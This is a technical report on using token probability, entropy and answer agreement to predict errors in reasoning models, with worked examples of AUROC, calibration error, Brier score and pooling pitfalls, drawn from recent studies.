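# Token probability, entropy and self-consistency as error signals in reasoning models

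## What the signals are and what they are asked to predict

Researchers use token probability, entropy and self-consistency to estimate whether a language model's answer is wrong when they don't have the right answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (piece of text) it might write next, and token probability and entropy summarize those probabilities. Self-consistency instead measures how often the model's answers match when it is asked the same question several times. None of these measures requires a second model trained to check the first. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have therefore used the token-level scores to choose among candidate answers, reward a model during training, and decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. Each use assumes that a confident output is more likely to be correct.

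### How a reasoning model writes

Models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Before each token, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position, based on all the text so far.

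The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. The software divides the raw scores by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 at T = 0.6. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses T = 0.6 in all its experiments. When T is near zero, the top token is chosen in almost every draw, so repeated runs produce more or less the same text and comparing them reveals nothing.

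A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide to such models, this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Here, "trace" means everything a model writes in response to one question, including the reasoning and the final answer. A trace that reaches the token limit may end before the model gives an answer, and evaluators usually score a trace without an answer as wrong.

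Developers train many smaller reasoning models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model's traces or token probabilities. This changes the student's next-token distributions, so it may also change how well those distributions indicate errors.

### The signals at a single token

The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so values closer to zero indicate greater confidence. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely one has a log probability of ln 0.7 = −0.357. If the model samples the third token instead, the log probability is ln 0.1 = −2.303.

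Token entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the same three tokens, the entropy terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with three candidates it peaks at ln 3 = 1.10, when all are equally likely. It does not depend on which token is drawn, so an unlikely token can be drawn where entropy is low, and its log probability is then very negative.

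There are several close relatives. Both Thoria and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues score the log probability of the top token, whether or not the model went on to write it. Thoria and colleagues also compute the margin, meaning the gap between the two highest probabilities. Zhou and colleagues include self-certainty, which averages the negative log probabilities of the K likeliest tokens, so that it rises as the runners-up become less likely. Here is how these behave on three small distributions:

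| Next-token probabilities | Top log probability | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Self-certainty (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.020 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 3.08 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.357 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.916 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 1.11 |

All four columns put the rows in the same order, but this is not guaranteed. If nearly all of the third token's probability in the middle row moved to the second token, giving 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, the top log probability would not change. Entropy would fall to 0.62 and self-certainty would double to 2.82, both indicating more certainty, but the margin would shrink to 0.40, indicating less. Results for one of these measures therefore may not hold for another.

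Temperature also complicates comparisons. The middle row has an entropy of 0.80 nats before scaling and 0.48 after scaling at T = 0.6, so a threshold in nats is hard to interpret without knowing which of these probabilities were used. Entropy rises with uncertainty while the other measures fall, so from here on we give entropy a minus sign to make a higher score always mean "more likely correct".

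### From tokens to answers

A trace contains thousands of tokens, but the question is about one answer, so the token-level numbers have to be reduced to a single score. There are two common ways to do this.

A trace-average score is the mean of a token-level quantity over every position in the trace. Averaging removes the most direct effect of length, because the sum of log probabilities over a long trace mostly reflects how much the model wrote. For example, a 5,000-token trace with a mean log probability of −0.10 has a total of −500, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷ for that exact text.

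An answer-token score uses only the tokens that state the final answer after the reasoning. It can differ greatly from the trace average. Suppose the 5,000-token trace ends with a one-token answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.5. The answer-token log probability is −0.69, a clear sign of uncertainty, but including that token moves the trace average only from −0.1000 to −0.1001. The average is therefore almost entirely a score for the reasoning.

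Agreement is the share of sampled traces for a question that give the most common final answer, so it doesn't require token probabilities. If eight samples split six to two, agreement is 0.75. Answer entropy applies the entropy formula to the same counts, giving −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56 nats. If the two dissenting samples also give different answers from each other, agreement is still 0.75 but answer entropy rises to 0.74 nats. Token entropy uses the same formula but measures uncertainty about the next token at one position, whereas answer entropy measures how much the final answers vary across whole attempts.

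Extracting answers takes some care. Thoria and colleagues told their models to put mathematical answers in a box, then extracted them by pattern matching. If a program like this treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers, agreement drops for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

This report examines three families of signals, which are trace-average scores, answer-token scores and agreement measures. The first two can be computed from a single trace but require access to token log probabilities, while agreement measures require several full traces and nothing else.

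### What counts as a good prediction

Nearly all of these studies use the signals to predict whether the final answer matches the answer key. Thoria and colleagues define a failure as any trace whose extracted final answer is incorrect. This definition counts bad reasoning as a success if it reaches the right answer, and good reasoning as a failure if the model makes a mistake in the last line.

A score can rank answers, meaning that correct ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also be calibrated, meaning that the scores match the actual rate of success, so that about 80 percent of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Neither property implies the other. Suppose half the answers in a set are wrong, and every correct answer scores 0.99 while every wrong one scores 0.98. The ranking is perfect, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would expect almost no errors.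 If every answer in the set scored 0.5 instead, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the mistakes. Ranking is enough for discarding the worst tenth of a batch, but deciding whether an answer is safe to act on also requires calibration. An average log probability or an entropy isn't on a scale of zero to one, so it can only be calibrated after some conversion, whereas agreement at least looks like a probability from the start.

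A score's usefulness also depends on which answers it has to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten responses to each. On one question, nine responses are correct and all ten score one. On the other, only one response is correct and all ten score zero. The score clearly identifies the harder question, so it could help a system decide when to call in a human. It could not help a system pick the best of ten attempts, because all ten responses to a question have the same score. Experiments that mix many questions can easily obscure the difference between these two uses.

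### Why a token probability is not a chance of being right

A next-token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, given the text so far. It can be higher or lower than the probability that the answer is correct.

Correct statements can have low probabilities because there are many ways to phrase them. A model about to state that x equals 4 might begin the sentence with "So", "Thus", "Therefore" or "Hence". If it spreads its probability evenly over the four, each gets 0.25 and the entropy at that position is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, even though all four sentences would give the same value of x. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong statement because it follows from an earlier mistake. Once a trace contains "7 × 8 = 54", a model asked to add one may well give 55 a probability close to 1, because 55 follows correctly from 54.

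Zhou and colleagues sorted the tokens in traces from five models into word-like text, punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits. Word-like tokens had the lowest average certainty in all five models and under all four certainty measures. When a word took up several tokens, the later tokens had higher certainty than the first. They suggest that the first token helps determine the word and the rest complete its spelling or grammatical form.

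A trace can therefore look more confident simply because it contains more algebra and less prose, an effect Zhou and colleagues describe. To use invented numbers, if word-like tokens average −0.4 and all others −0.1, a trace with equal parts of each averages −0.25, and a trace with 30 percent words averages −0.19. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this by leaving out tokens that are certain for trivial reasons, in this case the later pieces of words and numbers. This did not consistently improve the ranking, so those predictable pieces are not the whole problem.

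Answer-token scores avoid most of the problem with phrasing, since a short answer can be phrased in few ways, but they still depend on the reasoning that came before. A probability of 0.99 on the answer token means that the answer is nearly inevitable after these particular steps, and a different run might have taken other steps. Agreement comes closer to what one wants to know because it takes other runs into account. The probability that a model gives an answer to a question is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, and the share of samples that end in that answer estimates this total. But a high probability of giving an answer doesn't make the answer correct, since a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

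### Who can read the signals

Anyone who can afford to ask a model the same question repeatedly can compute agreement among the answers. Token scores require log probabilities, which the largest providers mostly don't supply for reasoning models.

In July 2025 Google made log probabilities available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives for each token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user called J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence from the newest models was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply said that it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The exchange does not cover Gemini 4.

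OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, but using it removes the reasoning under study. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", according to OpenAI's reasoning guide, so the same rule would make log probabilities unavailable for them. The interface also hides the reasoning tokens, so developers can't average over a full trace.

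Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always returns that field empty. Thoria and colleagues left Claude out of their experiments because it exposed no log probabilities. They got only the top 20 log probabilities per token from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now older models. Twenty are enough when the model is nearly certain, but they miss more of the probability when it is spread over many tokens, which is where an entropy measure ought to be most informative.

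Even agreement between sampled answers has become less convenient to study on closed models. Anthropic rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later, and its compatibility interface returns one answer per request. Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove temperature settings and requests for more than one candidate answer. Researchers can still send the same question many times, but they can't vary the temperature to see how it affects the spread of answers. They also pay for reasoning they never see. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, so eight samples of a single question could use 200,000 tokens.

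Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them and record every probability. For their open-weight models, Thoria and colleagues kept the top 200 log probabilities at each position, which capture around 99 percent of the probability. All five models that Zhou and colleagues tested are open-weight, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Such models trail the best closed ones. For now, only the companies that run GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can measure whether token scores behave the same way in those models.

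## How ranking and calibration are measured

Researchers usually use AUROC or PR-AUC to measure how well a score ranks answers, and expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how well it is calibrated. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. To see how these measures differ, suppose a model gives six answers. The four correct ones have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

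### AUROC

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a correct answer and S⁻ the score of a wrong one. The four correct and two wrong answers form 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both wrong ones, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than only the one at 0.3. The correct answer therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairs, which gives 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

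Some papers define AUROC in terms of uncertainty instead of confidence. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark for automatic grading, defines it as the chance that a wrong response has higher uncertainty than a correct one. The value is the same because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change the result of any pairwise comparison.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for log probabilities and entropies as well as for percentages. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how often an answer with a score of 0.9 is right. It also doesn't depend on how common errors are, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If every wrong answer appeared twice in the list, the number of pairs of right and wrong answers would double, but so would the number ranked correctly, and their ratio would stay the same.

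### ECE and the Brier score

To compute ECE, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the bins, and n_b is the number of answers in bin b. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins by default. With ten bins, each of the six answers above has its own bin, so each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1 and the ECE is 0.38. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper four answers have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the ECE drops to 0.05. Larger samples make the choice of bins less important. Kim and Kang had at least 734 answers in each experiment, and changing the method of estimating ECE moved their comparisons by only 0.005 to 0.027.

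ECE does not measure how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. If every answer gets a score equal to the model's overall accuracy, all of them fall into one bin where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

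Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A lower Brier score is better. The six answers have a Brier score of 0.19. Giving each of them a confidence of 0.67, their overall accuracy, would result in a score of 0.22. The varied confidences therefore have a better Brier score than the constant, although the constant has the better ECE.

This happens because the Brier score equals the average squared calibration error, minus the variance in accuracy between groups of answers with the same score, plus a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. A constant score equal to a has no calibration error and no variance between groups, so its Brier score is a(1 − a). The a(1 − a) term makes it hard to compare models. Such a score gets 0.24 for a model that is right 60 percent of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95 percent of the time, though it is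 equally useless for both.

### PR-AUC

PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, describes what happens when someone flags the lowest-scoring answers as likely errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of all the wrong answers that the flags catch. A common way to compute the area is

PR-AUC = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) P_k

where P_k and R_k are the precision and recall after flagging the k lowest-scoring answers. In the example, the lowest score belongs to a wrong answer, so precision there is 1. The other wrong answer is fourth from the bottom, where two of four flagged answers are wrong. Each catch adds half of the recall, which gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The match with the AUROC is a coincidence.

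PR-AUC depends on the error rate because precision does. If a threshold catches a share t of the wrong answers and also flags a share f of the correct ones, and the overall error rate is e, then

precision = e·t / (e·t + (1 − e)·f)

If a threshold catches 80 percent of errors and flags 10 percent of correct answers, the share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on the error rate. It is 89 percent when half of all answers are wrong, but only 30 percent when 5 percent are wrong, because there are many more correct answers to flag by mistake. The AUROC is the same in both cases. A score with no information has a PR-AUC equal to the error rate, so a PR-AUC of 0.30 is no better than chance if 30 percent of answers are wrong, but far better than chance if 2 percent are.

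PR-AUC also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. If we rank the six answers from the top and look for correct ones, the PR-AUC is 0.89 instead of 0.75. Like AUROC, PR-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't measure calibration.

| Measure | The six varied scores | A constant score of 0.67 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
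| ECE, two bins | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0 |
| PR-AUC for finding errors | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |

### Comparing answers to one question or to many

All of these measures can mislead when a study pools answers to different questions. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, nine of ten responses to the easy question are correct and all ten score one, while one of ten responses to the hard question is correct and all ten score zero. The ten correct and ten wrong responses form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a correct response to the easy question scores higher than a wrong response to the hard one. In another 18, both responses are to the same question, so they tie, and each tie counts as half, adding 9. In the last pair, the correct response to the hard question scores lower than the wrong response to the easy one. The pooled AUROC is therefore 90/100 = 0.9, although it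 is 0.5 within each question.

Zhou and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. For within-question AUROC, they calculate an AUROC from the responses to each question and average the results, giving every question equal weight. They have to leave out questions that the model always or never answers correctly, since those provide no pairs. For the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, they use a cross-question C-Index (concordance index):

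C-Index = Pr(S̄_q > S̄_r | a_q > a_r) + ½ Pr(S̄_q = S̄_r | a_q > a_r)

Here S̄_q is the average score of the responses to question q, and a_q is the share of those responses that are correct. S̄_r and a_r are defined the same way for question r. The C-Index is the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. In the example, the C-Index is 1.

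Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much each kind of pair contributes to a pooled result:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC for same-question pairs) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC for different-question pairs)

λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same question. If a study samples one response per question, λ is zero, and its AUROC contains no information about telling good attempts from bad ones at the same question. Sampling more helps less than one might expect. In Zhou and colleagues' data, which had many responses to each question, 99 percent of pairs still came from different questions. One of their scores was the logit gap, the difference in log probability between the likeliest token and the twentieth likeliest. Averaged over whole traces, it had an AUROC of 0.801 for different-question pairs and 0.583 for same-question pairs. The pooled value was 0.799,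 so the weaker result had almost no effect on it.

Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut scored each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This score uses nothing from the solution being scored, but its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed a published experiment with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. After the first four tokens of a trace, the probe predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When solutions were compared only with others to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, which is indistinguishable from chance.

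When there is only one attempt per question, Bulut recommends checking whether a signal improves on a baseline that uses only the question. In one such test, a baseline using the problem's difficulty rating, topic and simple text features reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding entropy and other signals from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The test had only 17 problems and two models, so the 95 percent interval for the change was wide, from −0.054 to +0.167, and is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

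Mixing datasets causes the same problem as mixing questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROCs over four parts of a benchmark but doesn't rely on them, because a score can get a high pooled AUROC just by separating the easy parts from the hard ones. Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

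Within-question AUROC leaves out questions that the model gets wrong every time. Zhou and colleagues could calculate it for only 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. The logit gap had a C-Index of 0.740 across all 1,290 combinations, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.615. When they calculated the C-Index from the 865 alone, it fell to 0.666, and its remaining advantage over the AUROC was small enough to be chance. Some of the logit gap's apparent ability to identify hard questions therefore came from questions at the extremes of difficulty.

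When a system chooses among several answers to the same question, only their confidence relative to each other matters. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used four kinds of confidence to weight votes among answers sampled from nine older models without reasoning training. They measured the share of same-question pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence.

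| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% |
| Average probability of the response's tokens | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked to rate 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% |

They rescaled each score before computing its ECE and Brier score. The 0-or-1 rating had by far the best ECE but was the worst at telling correct from wrong answers to a question and the least useful for voting. The token probability behind that rating was the most useful for voting. Within-question discrimination ranked all four methods correctly by their usefulness for voting, but neither ECE nor the Brier score did. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) follows this reasoning and averages AUROC over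 problems that have both correct and wrong samples.

### How the protocol changes the result

Even a within-question AUROC depends on choices that are easy to miss. In *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, an ICML workshop paper, Chi (2026) compared twelve methods of detecting wrong solutions from token-level data, ranging from the entropy of the last token to detailed descriptions of how entropy changes over a trace. For each of 400 math problems, Chi collected 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 64 from Llama-3.1-8B. Chi also used about 11,700 traces from Qwen3-32B on the MATH benchmark.

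Chi kept problems with at least two correct and two wrong solutions and compared solutions only within each problem. Some methods score a trace by its similarity to known correct and wrong solutions. For these, Chi excluded the trace being scored from the reference set, so that no trace was compared with itself. Among hard problems, 62 qualified for the Qwen coding model and 64 for Llama. The methods' median AUROCs on these problems were between 0.60 and 0.75.

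According to the conference abstract of *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, entropy-based methods that seem to exceed 0.80 in less controlled settings fall to this range. The paper's tables don't show that drop, and the 0.80 figure comes from the range of results in earlier studies, which used other models and tasks. In Chi's data, the AUROC of final-token entropy was lower when problems were pooled than when comparisons were made within each problem (0.54 versus 0.72 for the Qwen model, and 0.57 versus 0.75 for Llama).

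The within-problem numbers are high partly because of a generous scoring rule. For each problem, Chi took the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. The rule therefore uses the correct answers to decide whether high or low entropy counts as a sign of error. A useless score with AUROCs of 0.4 on one problem and 0.6 on another would normally average 0.5, but under this rule it averages 0.6. Chi measured the effect by randomly shuffling the labels, which gave about 0.58 to 0.60. The abstract gives the methods' advantage over shuffled labels as 0.00 to 0.17, while the text gives 0.05 to 0.15. The tabulated results fit the wider range, since the weakest method scored 0.602 where shuffled labels gave about 0.60.

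Chi also ran a stricter test, choosing one direction from some problems and applying it to others. Final-token entropy then fell to 0.47 for the Qwen model and 0.48 for Llama, slightly worse than guessing. Entropy averaged over the solution scored 0.53 and 0.48. A method that summarizes the shape of the entropy curve scored best, at about 0.60. These are the values that matter in practice, because choosing the right direction for each problem requires already knowing which answers are correct. The hard-problem results come from two models without specialized reasoning training, so they are better evidence about evaluation methods than about reasoning models.

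Kim and Kang studied how the text that comes before an answer affects the probability researchers compute for it. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer short questions from four datasets and to state how likely each answer was to be correct. They then kept the answers, stated probabilities and correctness labels fixed and recomputed only the token score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They computed this score with the answer placed after the bare question, and again with it placed after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

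With the bare question, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of the stated probabilities. With the original prompt, it rose to 0.757, higher than the stated probabilities. The increase appeared in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, the order of the two signals reversed by more than sampling noise could explain.

The average ECE of the token score was almost the same with the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), but the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. ECE uses absolute differences, so underconfidence and overconfidence can give the same value. A threshold chosen in one condition would work badly in the other.

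Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess rather than from where the answer started. Adding that instruction alone erased the stated probabilities' lead in AUROC. The rule for marking answers correct also mattered. When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting answers that contained the reference or were contained in it, the gap in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.181 with the bare question but only 0.005 with the original prompt.

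When a model is judging its own output, they recommend computing token scores with the prompt that produced the answer. They didn't test models that reason before answering, but the same logic suggests keeping the full reasoning in the context when scoring a final answer. Without it, the score measures how likely the model would be to give that answer without reasoning first.

### The guessing ceiling on multiple-choice tests

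On multiple-choice tests, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and no signal from the model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives the highest AUROC a signal can reach under this limit.

Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, which rearranges to

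K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Of the correct answers, a share K/a come from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c/a from luck. An ideal signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, so those pairs count fully. It can do no better than chance when comparing a lucky guess with an unlucky one, so those pairs count half:

ceiling = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model without reasoning training, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. The model's accuracy was 0.386 after Althoubi excluded responses that didn't match any option. That gives K = 0.136/0.75 = 0.181, so about 53 percent of its correct answers would be lucky guesses and the AUROC ceiling would be 0.735. Agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor compared with that ceiling than with a maximum of 1.

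The ceiling matters most when there are few options and accuracy is low. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options, the same model got 73 percent right, the ceiling was 0.980 and the observed AUROC was 0.867. Across eight model configurations and both tests, every observed AUROC was at least 0.094 below its ceiling.

The calculation assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. If every wrong sample were an independent random guess, two wrong answers to the same four-option question would match a third of the time. In Althoubi's own data, Gemma-3-12B's wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond matched 62 percent of the time, so the model often returns to the same wrong option.

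A model that lacks the knowledge to answer might repeat itself because of an arbitrary bias, for example toward whichever option comes first. It would then still be right about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling would be unchanged. Or it might repeat itself because of a misconception that leads it to a particular wrong option. It would then be right less than a quarter of the time, so fewer of its correct answers would be lucky and the true ceiling would be higher.

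To see how much this matters, replace c with g, the model's actual chance of being right when it doesn't know the answer. The ceiling becomes 1 − g(1 − a) / (2a(1 − g)). With Gemma-3-12B's accuracy of 0.386, this gives:

| Chance of being right without knowing (g) | Share of correct answers due to luck | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always misled) | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 0.91 |
| 0.25 (random choice among four) | 53% | 0.735 |
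| 0.33 (one wrong option ruled out) | 80% | 0.60 |

Althoubi argues that any error in the assumption makes the bound harder to satisfy, because partial knowledge lowers the ceiling. Partial knowledge does lower it in the last row, where the model rules out one option and guesses among the other three, but misconceptions raise it. An AUROC of 0.605 could therefore be close to the ceiling or far below it, depending on why the model makes its mistakes.

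Reordering the options would help to tell these cases apart, since a model that answers from knowledge or from a misconception should choose the same option wherever it appears. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority voting from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that position explains much of the agreement on such tests. Measuring how much of Gemma-3-12B's agreement has the same cause would require repeating the experiment on that model.

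## Probability and entropy averaged over the whole trace

A trace-average score gives every token in a trace the same weight. It takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities as it writes. How well the score ranks answers depends heavily on the token score and the model, and the results range from useful to no better than chance.

### From token scores to one number

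For a trace of N tokens, the simplest average is

mean log probability = (1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of minus this mean. A mean of −0.10 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.11. Perplexity ranks traces in exactly the reverse order, so it contains the same information.

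Other averages use the distribution at each position, not just the probability of the token the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues compare four of these, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In the formulas below, p₁ is the probability of the most likely token and p₂₀ is the probability of the 20th most likely. The trace's score is the mean over all N positions.

| Token score | Formula at one position | Weight given to unlikely tokens |
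|---|---|---|
| Top log probability | ln p₁ | None |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | Proportional to their probability |
| Self-certainty | −(1/20) Σ ln pⱼ | Same as for the likeliest token |
| Logit gap | ln p₁ − ln p₂₀ | Full weight on the twentieth, none on the rest |

At a temperature of 1, the expected log probability of the next token is Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which is the negative entropy, so mean log probability and mean negative entropy are close over a long trace. At lower temperatures, the mean log probability rises above the mean negative entropy.

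Self-certainty and the logit gap behave differently from entropy because they depend heavily on tokens that the model would almost never write. If the twentieth token's probability falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, entropy changes by less than 0.00002 nats, but self-certainty rises by 0.23 and the logit gap by 4.6. The measures can disagree about which of two positions is more certain. For example, the model might give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at position A, and the other eighteen a billionth each. At position B, it might give one token 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nineteen. Position B is more certain by entropy, but position A is more certain by self-certainty and the logit gap.

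| Token score | Position A | Position B | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top log probability | −0.105 | −0.010 | B |
| Negative entropy | −0.33 | −0.09 | B |
| Self-certainty | 18.8 | 7.2 | A |
| Logit gap | 20.6 | 7.5 | A |

A practical advantage of the logit gap is that it ranks a fixed set of traces the same way at any temperature, because changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor. The ranking by entropy can change with temperature.

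Computing entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens usually introduces little error. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, tested this on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that they prompted for an answer at every point in its traces. The top 20 tokens held 99.87 percent of the probability on average, which limits the error to 0.031 bits, compared with an average entropy of about 0.66 bits. At the 99th percentile, however, the error could be as large as 0.56 bits.

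### What an average can hide

Most tokens in a trace are routine, and averaging over them dilutes the signal from the few that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has 980 tokens with an entropy of 0.02 nats and 20 with an entropy of 1.5. The total is 19.6 + 30 = 49.6 nats, so the mean is about 0.050. If three of the routine tokens became as uncertain as those 20, the mean would rise only to about 0.054. It would rise as much if each of the 980 routine tokens gained less than 0.005 nats, perhaps from slightly wordier phrasing. Real traces can be much longer. Zhou and colleagues' traces averaged about 10,000 tokens, and at that length a single token at 1.5 nats adds only 0.00015 to the mean.

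A confident mistake doesn't show up in the average, because a wrong digit written with a probability of 0.99 looks like any other routine token. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that looks for a sharp rise in entropy and has the model rewrite its solution from there. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They inspected the problems the model still got wrong by hand and found that 34 percent of them, or 7.6 percent of all the problems, were confident errors with no noticeable spike in entropy.

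Averages can also miss when a model switches answers partway through a trace, as Zhu and colleagues describe. The model may be confident at almost every position, so the mean entropy is low, although another run might well end with a different answer. Zhu and colleagues add up the entropies of the prompted answers instead of averaging them, so long periods of indecision count for more. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this total had a correlation of 0.60 with answer entropy on GPQA-Diamond and 0.82 on competition mathematics. However, the model was wrong in every sample on four of the 60 science questions with the lowest answer entropy.

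### How well the averages rank answers

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed test of trace averages in reasoning models. They tested five open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B-A4B) on questions from GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each model answered every question 512 times at a temperature of 0.6, which produced 660,480 responses in total. They left out almost all responses without a final answer, so a score couldn't appear accurate just by detecting unfinished traces.

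The table gives the within-question AUROC first and the cross-question C-Index second. Both are averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Logit gap | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Top log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 / 0.764 | 0.672 / 0.752 | 0.499 / 0.647 | 0.493 / 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 / 0.758 | 0.644 / 0.750 | 0.502 / 0.643 | 0.501 / 0.642 |
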